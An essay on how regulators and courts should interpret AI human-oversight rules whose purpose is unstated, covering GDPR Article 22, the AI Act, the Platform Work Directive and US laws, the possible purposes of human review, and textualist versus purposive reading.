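# How regulators and courts should read AI oversight rules whose purpose is unstated

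## What oversight rules say and what they leave out

In law, human oversight is any arrangement in which a person monitors, reviews, corrects or stops an AI system. Legislators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and many US states now require some form of it, mostly where software helps to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover, or who keeps an account on a delivery platform. Many of these laws do not explain what the person is meant to achieve. This omission matters mainly when the person does almost nothing, because a regulator or court must then decide whether that is enough to comply.

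Suppose a bank's software scores a loan applicant and recommends refusal. An employee clicks "approve" to accept the recommendation, and the bank sends the refusal. A human decided in the sense that an employee with authority acted and no refusal would have gone out without the click, but in another sense the software settled the matter and the employee passed it on. Knowing what the employee read, how long it took and whether a different answer was possible would help determine whether a human decided, but only if we also knew which of those facts count in law.

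The refusal is an automated decision in the broad sense, meaning a decision about a person that software produced wholly or partly. It may also be "solely automated", the legal term for a decision in which no human plays a legally relevant part. The bank's duties can depend on whether it is.

### Four forms of rule

One common type of oversight rule limits decisions that software makes alone. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain "human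 intervention", give their point of view and contest the decision. A human can therefore take part before the decision is made, which puts it outside Article 22, or intervene afterwards at the person's request, but the legislators defined neither role.

Whether Article 22 applies to the bank depends on the word "solely". If the click counts as a human part in the decision, the article and its safeguards no longer apply. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, tells the public that processing is automated where it happens "without human intervention". Taken literally, that definition would let the bank argue that a click is an intervention. It also gives the bank a reason to put somebody at the screen, preferably somebody who does little, since that costs less.

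The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed restructuring it as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Member states seem to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, noted that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The Council settled its position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position, and the existing text applies until the talks finish.

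*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the parties that develop or market AI, to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The duty is to make oversight possible, so it concerns the employee's screen, and whether the employee could have understood the score and overridden it, more than the click. An employee could still ignore an excellent interface. A separate article requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to competent people. Article 14 is not yet enforceable. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, under amendments the Council approved in June 2026, it applies from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

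The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, puts the requirement more bluntly for people who find work through apps. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". This looks like the most demanding of the European rules because it has no "solely" for a platform to exploit, but the Directive does not define "taken". It requires the staff who carry out a platform's general oversight to have "the competence, training and authority necessary", including the power to override the software, but sets no such requirement for the person who decides to suspend a courier. Article 11 requires platforms to give written reasons for account terminations "taken or supported by an automated decision-making system", so the drafters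 evidently expected software to go on contributing, but they did not specify how far the human may rely on it. Article 11 is headed "Human review", yet its text gives the worker a right to have "the digital labour platform" review a decision and does not use the word "human" again.

The remaining approach is to define human involvement in the law itself. California's privacy regulations are the leading American example. Under them, a person counts as involved only if he or she can interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The bank's employee would have trouble meeting that definition just by clicking. British legislators supplied only part of a definition. Under the UK version of the GDPR, as Mishcon de Reya's *article 22a* reproduces it, anyone judging whether there was "meaningful human involvement" must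 consider, among other things, how far profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics) produced the decision. That provision names one relevant factor but leaves the regulator or court applying the rule to decide what "meaningful" means.

Many US measures lack definitions of this kind. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveyed state and federal measures and found that legislators variously required "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" and "intervention". A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement". A 2026 California bill on employment decisions, SB 947, would require much more of the reviewer, who would have to corroborate the software's recommendation independently and compile separate evidence about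 the worker. Some measures also excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has looked at the document, and Khan writes that in these cases "even a cursory review can become an escape clause".

### Three degrees of silence

Most of these rules have a purpose stated somewhere, whether in the operative text (the articles or sections that bind), an introductory statement of reasons, or drafting papers such as committee reports. The barest American provisions come closest to having none, because state statutes usually lack a formal statement of reasons and a short bill may leave a thin drafting record. Even so, an enforcer who looked hard for the Virginia law's purpose would probably find some evidence of it, if only a sponsor's remarks, and would then have to decide how much weight those remarks deserve.

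More often, the purpose is stated outside the binding text. EU laws begin with recitals, numbered statements of reasons that guide interpretation but do not bind by themselves. Article 22 of the GDPR contains no stated purpose, but in recital 71 the legislators listed their concerns about automated evaluation: inaccurate data, errors, and discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin or health. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union drew on that recital to conclude that Article 22 exists to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing.

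Recital 71 helps, though less than it might seem to. To deal with errors, it calls for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and technical and organisational measures. It mentions human intervention in a different sentence, beside the rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision. An enforcer can learn from the recital which harms the legislators feared, but it is much harder to tell whether they expected the bank's employee to catch the software's mistakes or to listen to the applicant.

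Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive belongs in the same category, and of the three European rules it gives an enforcer the weakest clue to its purpose. The recitals say that a human should always take decisions such as closing an account "considering the serious impact" on the worker. This explains why those decisions require a human when the assignment of a single delivery does not, but not what the human should contribute. The preceding recital offers a hint when it observes that platform workers may have no direct contact with a human manager, but the drafters attached that observation to the general duty of oversight. The binding text does have a purpose clause, but it is close to circular, because Article 1 lists the promotion of "human oversight" among the Directive's own aims, next to transparency, fairness, safety and accountability. If oversight is itself the goal, an enforcer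 cannot use that goal to judge how much oversight is enough.

Article 14 of the AI Act has a different weakness. Its binding text states the purpose of oversight, which is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", but that purpose is broad. A bank employee who reads every file reduces the risk of unjust refusals, and so does one who reads every tenth file. The purpose alone does not show which of them the bank needs. The word "minimise" suggests the stricter arrangement, but the next paragraph of the article requires only that oversight be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

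The aim behind California's definition is also too general to settle cases. The definition has no purpose clause, and the voters who passed the underlying privacy act in 2020 described the act's purpose as further protecting consumers' rights, including privacy. The vagueness matters less here because the regulators described conduct that an investigator can look for. It is still a problem in borderline cases, for instance in deciding how much analysis is enough to meet the definition. The problem is greater for the British formula, because it is hard to judge whether involvement is "meaningful" without some idea of what it is meant to achieve.

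### Who enforces the rules

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR by investigating, deciding complaints and imposing fines, and courts review what they do. The *OQ* case, which followed this process, began when a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

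In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court paused the case and asked the CJEU what Article 22 means, as national courts may do when a dispute depends on EU law. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023, more than five years after the complaint, that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It left the outcome of the case to the Wiesbaden court.

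In the same judgment, the judges rejected SCHUFA's argument that a court reviewing an authority's decision on a complaint may check only whether the authority met its procedural obligations. The court may review the decision in full, so it can always reconsider the authority's reading of "solely". The judges also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. A bank therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that no applicant objected.

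National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU requirements, will be the main enforcers of the AI Act's high-risk rules. For a bank, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to the authority, which will use the complaint to supervise the system but will not open a case about the complainant's own loan. An applicant who wants a loan refusal reconsidered will usually do better under the GDPR.

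Under the Platform Work Directive, data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of the chapter on algorithmic management, including Article 10(5), and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling. Other national authorities and the courts deal with the rest. Unions and similar bodies can bring or support cases. Courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence even if it is confidential, so a platform that pleaded trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did, would be in a weaker position.

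All of this depends on national legislation, because a directive binds governments, which must write it into their own law before it binds companies. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and 23 of the 27 member states missed it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), published the next day. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries that were ready on the eve of the deadline. In most of the countries that missed it, a courier whose account suddenly disappears has no national version of Article 10(5) to rely on, however "taken by a human being" is interpreted, and must use the GDPR instead.

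No single body enforces AI oversight rules in the United States. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce the California regulations. Elsewhere, the legislature chooses an agency or official to enforce the rules, often one that already supervises the sector, such as an insurance regulator. Courts become involved when an agency sues, when a company challenges an agency's order, or when an affected person sues under a statute that permits it. Many state technology laws do not permit suits by affected people, so the meaning of "human review" in those laws depends in practice on which cases one public office chooses to pursue.

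### Two ways of reading

These enforcers don't all read laws the same way. Textualism means reading a law by what its words meant to a reasonable reader, in context, when the legislature enacted it. In the case of the bank's employee, a textualist judge would ask whether such a reader would describe the refusal as "based solely on automated processing". Purposive reading means choosing, among the meanings the words can bear, the one that best serves the law's aim. A purposive judge would ask which meaning of "solely" protects the applicant from the harm the legislators had in mind, and to answer that, the judge needs to know what they wanted the employee to do.

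## What a human reviewer might be for, and how each purpose changes the test

Legislators could have wanted several different things from the bank's employee, and a click would be enough for some of them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe nine roles that a person might play in a decision made with software. They complain that policymakers who require a human rarely say which role they have in mind, so nobody can judge afterwards whether adding the person worked. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, makes a similar complaint about weapons policy, where most proposals rely on phrases such as "meaningful human control". According to PRIO, the Norwegian peace research institute where she works, she argues that policymakers need a taxonomy of the purposes, types and targets of human involvement.

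The purpose of human review affects when the reviewer should be involved, as well as how hard they should work. A human may prevent the most mistakes by testing the software before anyone uses it, but if the aim is to keep machines from making the final decision about someone's life, the human has to come at the end.

An employee could fill two of the nine roles by doing almost nothing. In what Crootof and colleagues call a "warm body" role, the human is there to keep a job. In a "stand-in" role, the human is there to show that somebody has done something about automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that this describes many current reviewers. Token review, in which a person formally approves the output without assessing it, would serve either purpose. An enforcer is unlikely to find such a purpose in a privacy law, but token review is inadequate only if the law has a more demanding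 aim. The other seven roles have such aims, though two of them matter less for loans (taking over when a system breaks down, and linking it to its users).

### Correcting errors

Software makes mistakes, and a person can catch some of them. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The gap is large, though the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways and 44% is still a dreadful error rate. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

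In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) objects that a reviewer who can correct mistakes can also add them. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate overall. Whether review helps therefore depends on how often reviewers correct mistakes and how often they add them, and enforcers often don't know either rate.

Suppose a lender's AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses a share *f* of the 900 right ones. The number of errors left at the end is:

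100(1 − *d*) + 900*f*

The override rate, meaning the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes, is (100*d* + 900*f*) / 1,000. Four reviewers might perform as follows.

| Reviewer | *d* | *f* | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones reversed | Final errors | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Overrides freely | 0.30 | 0.05 | 30 | 45 | 115 | 7.5% |
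| Overrides sparingly | 0.30 | 0.02 | 30 | 18 | 88 | 4.8% |
| Overrides expertly | 0.75 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 7.5% |

The employee who overrides freely leaves more errors than the one who approves everything. The employee who overrides sparingly catches as many mistakes as the one who overrides freely, but changes fewer recommendations and leaves fewer errors, so a higher override rate can mean worse review. The same rate of 7.5% is also compatible with excellent work, as the last row shows.

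Review breaks even when it adds as many errors as it removes. With 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, this happens when 900*f* = 100*d*, or *f* = *d*/9, where *f* is the share of right recommendations the reviewer overrides and *d* is the share of wrong ones the reviewer corrects. For a reviewer who corrects 30% of the wrong recommendations, the break-even *f* is about 3.3%. This threshold is low because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one. Review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are correct. The reviewer who overrides freely is right in 30 of 75 overrides and so adds errors overall, while the one who overrides sparingly is right in 30 of 48 and reduces them.

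The threshold also falls as the software improves. If an update cuts the lender's wrong recommendations from 100 to 20, the break-even *f* drops to about 0.6%. The sparing reviewer, who reduced errors before the update, now raises the total from 20 to about 34 without working any differently.

An enforcer who thinks the rule's purpose is to correct errors should therefore ask for a sample of overrides and approvals, and for some independent way of telling which were right. This is difficult in lending because an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay. The bank could ask experienced underwriters to decide a sample of applications again without seeing the software's answer. Someone must also decide whether all errors count equally. If the free overrider's 75 changes all turned refusals into loans, there would be 30 fewer unjust refusals and 45 more bad loans. A legislator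 who thought an unjust refusal was more than one and a half times as bad as a bad loan would still prefer that reviewer to having no reviewer.

### Attending to individual circumstances

A recommendation can be sound on the data the software had and still be wrong for the person. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion should adjust the estimate. A similar case in lending might be an applicant whose missed payments all date from a single hospital stay.

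Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, treats this as a requirement of justice. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgment can provide it. More data would not help, because a program that learns from past applicants still generalises, however much it knows about the current one. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects the idea to Aristotle's remark that one cannot speak rightly about some things in general terms, and to the German legal term *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

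Human deciders may not work this way. Huq points out that even good human judgment often rests on generalisations and that designers can feed individual evidence to a machine. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a handful of cues can model judges' bail decisions accurately, which suggests that the judges considered little that was peculiar to each defendant. The paper still accepts a case for letting people override an algorithm where the data contain errors or the facts are unusual. This claim is narrower than Binns's and easier to defend, because it requires only that reviewers recognise exceptions.

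Huq also has a legal objection. Some laws fix a closed list of relevant facts, as a speed limit does, and a reviewer applying such a law may not consider anything else. If a statute makes income the only test for a benefit, for example, the claimant's illness is irrelevant.

Where the law leaves room for judgment, an enforcer should ask what the reviewer could learn that the software could not, and whether the reviewer had authority to act on it. Written reasons for overrides are good evidence, since they should mention facts missing from the software's input. An enforcer can learn little from the override rate, because exceptional cases are rare by definition. The error count won't help much either, because some of the 45 "right" recommendations that the free overrider reversed may have been right only for the average applicant with that record.

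### Preventing discrimination

Facial recognition software has misidentified Black women more often than white men, and Crootof and colleagues think this may be why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado required a person to verify its matches. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, attribute a similar aim to the AI Act, reasoning that its oversight duty protects fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. They admit this may be expecting a lot of the overseers, who may trust the system too much or have too little time or knowledge to challenge it.

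Someone verifying a facial match can compare two photographs, but a loan officer sees one file at a time, and discrimination in lending usually appears as a pattern across many. An unjustified refusal of a woman looks much like any other refusal. Huq argues that designers can reduce bias centrally by repairing the tool, whereas spreading discretion among many officials gives their own prejudices more scope. Repair involves a choice, as he concedes, because several common measures of equal error rates cannot all be satisfied at once, and that choice remains even with a human reviewer.

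For this purpose, an enforcer needs refusal and error rates for each group, before and after human review. A conscientious employee who has never seen these rates offers little assurance. A team that checks them every month and can suspend the system offers more, even if its members never open an application. The most useful human may therefore have no part in individual decisions, which fits poorly with rules such as Article 22 of the GDPR that are about individual decisions.

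### Respecting dignity

Some lawyers think it is degrading for a machine to decide something important about a person, however accurate the machine is. Crootof and colleagues cite Lee Bygrave, a privacy scholar who feared that people's "data shadows" would displace the people themselves. Members of the public also raised indignity as a concern, along with arbitrariness and generalisation, in three experimental studies of how people judge algorithmic decisions (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*). In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the common argument that human judgment is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They think it leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people.

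Crootof and colleagues separate a strong version of the dignity argument from a weak one. On the strong version, human involvement shows respect in itself. On the weak version, it shows respect because the human does something useful for the applicant, such as taking account of context or hearing a challenge. An enforcer who accepts only the weak version can use the tests for those purposes instead of a separate test for dignity.

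Huq disputes the strong version on factual grounds. He writes that appearing before an official who sizes you up in a few minutes can be humiliating, especially in welfare offices and criminal courts that process people in bulk. The official may dislike you, and you must expose your failings to a powerful stranger. Many people might prefer an impersonal machine. He also distrusts the word "dignity", citing a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that human contact always dignifies. It is a weaker reply to an applicant who would have welcomed a human decision and got only an official's click, and nobody has shown that such applicants are rare.

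Under the strong version, the test is whether a person gave the applicant real consideration, and error rates are irrelevant. An enforcer could check how long the employee spent on the case, which documents they opened, and whether they can explain the case without reading from the screen. A defender of dignity could hardly accept token review, since an employee who has not looked at the file has treated the applicant as an item in a queue.

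### Making a decision contestable

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, when she applied for federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq, who retells the story, draws from it the argument that affected people often have information the system lacks and need a human to give it to. Crootof and colleagues add that reasons matter too, because a person who knows why an application failed can decide whether to accept the result or fight it.

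Huq replies that some people who appeal will be "Elizabeth Taylors" rather than Catherine Taylors. The system correctly turned them down, but they can tell a persuasive story. Wealth, education and confidence are probably better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. A reviewer can't easily tell the two kinds of appellant apart, and each wrongly granted benefit may come at the expense of somebody who needed it. Huq would rather spend the money on improving the data and the model, since that also helps people who never appeal.

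The disagreement depends largely on whether better engineering could have supplied the missing fact. It probably could have in Taylor's case, because a more careful check would not have flagged her, but not in a case where only the applicant knew the fact. Huq also accepts that individual complaints may help reveal systemic faults, which is a reason to keep them alongside the repairs he favours.

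Contestation happens after the decision, so the first employee's behaviour is weak evidence of whether applicants could contest it. The enforcer should look at whether applicants learned that they could object, received the actual reasons, and could submit new facts, and whether somebody with authority to change the result then considered the case afresh. The enforcer should check the reasons with particular care, because Crootof and colleagues warn that if the employee does not understand the software's recommendation, the explanation is little more than a rationalisation after the event. An applicant who rebuts that explanation has not addressed the real basis for the decision. If hundreds of people object and none succeeds, the enforcer should also ask why.

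### Having someone to hold responsible

Software is not a legal person, so it cannot compensate a victim, and the prospect of punishment does not deter it. Corrêa and colleagues therefore present human oversight partly as a way of keeping a person answerable, such as a doctor who reviews and confirms an AI diagnosis. The argument is weaker for the bank than for the doctor, because a bank is a legal person that can pay damages and fines whether or not an employee approved the decision. If the purpose of a rule about lenders is responsibility, the legislators presumably wanted an individual to feel responsible for each decision.

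The danger is that the individual becomes a scapegoat. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from M.C. Elish, who compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Their example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control by accident. The US Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

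A signature is enough to identify somebody to blame. To show that the blame would be fair, the lender would need evidence that the employee had, in the words of Crootof and colleagues, "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision". Training records and job descriptions are some evidence of power and judgment. Workloads are better evidence of time, and enforcers can usually check them.

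### Slowing a process down

A human reviewer is sometimes useful because people are slow. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could curb high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, by requiring a human to approve each trade. Huq argues that automation makes each further use of state power easier, so requiring a human step limits how often officials use it. He gives lethal drones as a case where that restraint might be valuable.

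Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits shows what officials can lose when they remove the delay. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, reports that the state meant to use AI to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The software would draft a recommendation from the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee would sign or revise it. If three hours of attention protected claimants, the signature is a poor substitute. But the delay hurt claimants who were waiting for rent money. Huq concludes that friction is good or bad depending on the activity. That seems right, so an enforcer should not assume that a review rule is meant to slow decisions without some sign of it in the law.

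If the reviewer's purpose is to slow decisions down, compliance would be measured by how many decisions each reviewer makes per day and whether that number rose when the software arrived. The quality of the reviewer's thinking would hardly matter. A compulsory waiting period might work just as well, which is a reason to doubt that legislators who specifically asked for a human wanted only delay.

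### The same lender under other purposes

In the earlier example, the free overrider leaves 115 errors and the employee who approves everything leaves 100. Suppose the free overrider spends ten minutes on each file, reads the applicant's documents and has full authority to change the result, while the other employee spends ten seconds and reads only the score.

If the purpose is accuracy, the lender would do better with the clicker or with no reviewer. On the strong version of the dignity argument, the free overrider is better regardless of the 15 extra errors, because the free overrider considered every applicant and the clicker considered none.

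If the purpose is to let applicants contest decisions, the facts so far do not settle either case. The lender fails if it sends refusals without reasons and does not consider objections, even with the diligent employee at the screen. It could pass with the clicker there if it gives accurate reasons and a different officer reopens disputed cases, although the original decision could still be "solely automated" under Article 22.

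If the purpose of review is to make someone responsible for the decision, a reviewer who is free to override the system can fairly be held to account, including for errors, because people can answer for bad judgment only if they exercised judgment. The lender can just as easily name an employee who has ten seconds and a score before clicking, but that employee can fairly be held to account only for failing to refuse the job.

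Two investigators could therefore agree on every fact about this lender and reach opposite conclusions, each applying a sensible test.

### When the purposes conflict

A lender might try to serve all seven purposes by appointing one excellent employee, but the duties conflict. Time spent hearing one applicant's story delays everyone waiting behind them. An employee who expects to be blamed for bad loans has a reason to follow the software, because a mistake the software recommended is easier to excuse.

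Deciding also conflicts with supervising. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between a person whose input the process needs to produce a result and a person who watches a process that would run anyway and can step in. The bank's employee is the first kind, because no refusal goes out without the employee's click. Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the AI Act's sense is the second job, and that having to click "approve" on every case does not make someone an overseer. One person can do both jobs, but working inside the process may reduce the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest having somebody independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

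The hardest conflict is between considering individual circumstances and treating people equally. Binns acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency and non-discrimination, and Huq gives a large-scale example from US federal sentencing. Until 2005, sentencing guidelines bound judges to ranges calculated from a fixed set of factors, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities did too. Judges may have been responding to real differences between offenders that the guidelines ignored. Huq doubts this, but he accepts that disparities alone do not prove a system unjust.

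The lender can have the same problem even when its overall figures improve. Suppose the 1,000 applicants divide equally into two ethnic groups and the software makes 50 mistakes in each. The sparing reviewer, whom the lender has told to consider personal hardship, corrects 30 mistakes and adds 18, so the total falls from 100 to 88. But the reviewer finds accounts of hardship more convincing from people of a familiar background, and 25 of the 30 corrections go to one group. If the new mistakes fall evenly, that group ends with 34 mistakes and the other with 54, up from the software's 50. The lender could narrow the gap by specifying which hardships count and how much, but each such instruction replaces some of the reviewer's judgment with a rule that the software could apply itself.

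## How textualists and purposivists read the same duty

An enforcer can rarely choose freely among the purposes a reviewer might serve. It starts with a text and a way of reading it, and one invented clause is enough to compare the two main ways: "A natural person shall review each recommendation of an automated system before it takes effect." Assume the clause binds the bank from the earlier example, and the statute has no purpose clause and does not define "review". The bank's employee sees the word "Refuse" and a score, and clicks "approve" about five seconds later, as with every other recommendation that day. Has the bank complied?

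Judges of both schools would begin in much the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, judges often start with the ordinary meaning of the words, then look at the rest of the statute, and may then turn to canons, or rules of thumb for reading legal language. The two schools disagree about what should take priority, especially when the legislature probably did not foresee the situation. For example, legislators who wrote "review" may well have pictured somebody reading, and not considered that a reviewer might face a queue of "approve" buttons.

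### The textualist reading

A textualist starts with the ordinary meaning of the verb "review." "I reviewed the contract but didn't look at it" is close to a contradiction, so reviewing seems to imply some examination. It doesn't imply a minimum time, because "I reviewed the contract quickly" is good English. It also doesn't imply training or the power to change the result, since anyone can review a restaurant online and film critics review films they can't change.

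The bank's best argument is that the clause requires the employee to review "each recommendation" and does not mention the applicant's file. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, or 20 words in five seconds, and the screen shows fewer than 20, so the employee has arguably examined the whole recommendation. But a recommendation is a proposal, and a person who reviews a proposal normally considers whether to accept it, which nobody can do from the word "Refuse" and a number. That seems the better view, though a careful textualist could disagree.

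Surrounding provisions might help. If another section requires a manager to "approve" large transfers, legislators presumably meant something different by "review" here, which hurts the case of a bank that treats the two words as the same. But if a further section requires "a qualified engineer" to inspect cash machines, the plain "natural person" in the invented clause looks deliberate, which weakens the argument for trained reviewers.

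Textualists also use canons of interpretation, including a familiar one under which judges try to give every word some effect. If a click without examination were enough, "review" would add nothing to "approve". Likewise, "before it takes effect" would have little point if a recommendation went ahead whatever the reviewer found, so a textualist might infer that somebody must be able to stop it. That person need not be the reviewer, since the words would still fit an employee who could only phone a supervisor. Textualism gets little closer than this to requiring that reviewers have override power, and the rule has no wording that could support a requirement for training or a minimum review time.

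The five seconds still count as evidence, because an employee who spent five seconds on a twelve-page file did not examine it. But five seconds is enough when the software recommends returning a form because the signature is missing, so a textualist could not turn the evidence into a general rule about time. The textualist would leave the question of whether quick reviews lead to more unjust refusals to the legislature.

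As Nelson (2005) points out, no textualist favours isolating statutory language from its context. A literalist, by contrast, might accept that an employee whose eyes passed over the screen had "reviewed" it. Even Scalia and Garner (2012), in *Reading Law*, a treatise that textualist judges often cite, give purpose a role. One of their fundamental principles is the presumption against ineffectiveness, under which judges should favour a reading that furthers the document's purpose over one that obstructs it, provided the words permit that reading. If the words leave open whether a click is a "review", a textualist can use this presumption to decide, but cannot use it to add a training requirement that the words do not contain.

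A judge can also stop too early. Basile (2024) distinguishes ordinary meaning, what a text would convey to a reasonable English user in everyday communication, from plain meaning, a judgment that what the text conveys in context is clear. He complains that courts assume the everyday sense, treat it as plain and then consider themselves bound by it. Courts could easily make this mistake with "review" because it has technical uses. Appeal courts "review" lower courts' decisions, sometimes afresh and sometimes with great deference, and banks have credit reviews with their own procedures. A judge should find out whether the clause uses a technical sense before declaring the everyday one plain.

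Textualists also disagree with one another. Justice Elena Kagan once said that "we're all textualists now", but Nourse (2019) observes that US Supreme Court justices who share the method still reach different results. She contrasts "hard" textualists such as Justices Scalia and Gorsuch, who insist that the text can answer every case, with "low-key" ones such as Kagan. Kagan took the remark back in her 2022 dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA*, accusing her colleagues of being textualists only when it suited them.

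### When an agency has its own reading

How judges read a clause like this now matters more in the United States, because federal courts no longer defer to agencies on the meaning of statutes. For forty years after *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable reading by the federal agency that administered it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must use their independent judgment about what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's reasoning if they find it persuasive.

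Suppose a federal agency administered the invented clause and interpreted "review" to require a trained employee and at least three minutes per file. Under *Chevron*, its lawyers would have argued that "review" was ambiguous and three minutes reasonable. They must now persuade a judge that theirs is the best reading of the word, which gives little support for a three-minute minimum. Their case would be much stronger if Congress had added "as the agency may define", because *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to delegate such choices. The judge would then check mainly whether the agency had stayed within the delegation.

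Most American oversight rules are state law, and *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts interpreting state law. States have their own positions on deference to agencies, and some ended it before *Loper Bright*. Wisconsin's Supreme Court and Florida's voters both did so in 2018.

### Hart, Fuller and the unfinished statute

Textualists need words to have a fairly settled meaning before anyone asks what a rule is for. Two legal philosophers debated in the *Harvard Law Review* whether words have such a meaning. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate through rules at all. He called these cases the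 core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones around them the penumbra. In his view, logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding it, and a sound decision depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

Hart's scheme fits the invented clause well, although he was defending the separation of law from morals and wrote before "textualism" had its current American sense. An employee who opens the file, reads it and considers whether to refuse is in the core of "review". A script that clicks by itself is outside the clause, because no natural person takes part. The five-second click is in the penumbra, so on Hart's account the judge cannot decide it from the word alone.

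Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that people rely on a rule's purpose even in core cases. He argued that they can exclude a noisy car from the park "without thinking" only because the car would have to go whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to keep strollers safe. To test Hart's view, he imagined that local patriots wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal as a memorial, and asked whether the truck, which is certainly a vehicle, falls within the core.

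Another of Fuller's examples is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. falls asleep sitting upright. Another man settles down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, yet Fuller suggests that a judge could free him, fine the man with the blanket, and still be faithful to the law.

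Similar cases could arise at the bank. One employee might study an application thoroughly on Monday, work out that the applicant can't afford the loan, and click two seconds after the software's recommendation appears on Tuesday. Another might leave every file open for ten minutes while doing a crossword, then approve whatever the software recommended. An inspector who went by time at the screen would penalise the first employee, the only one who had assessed an application.

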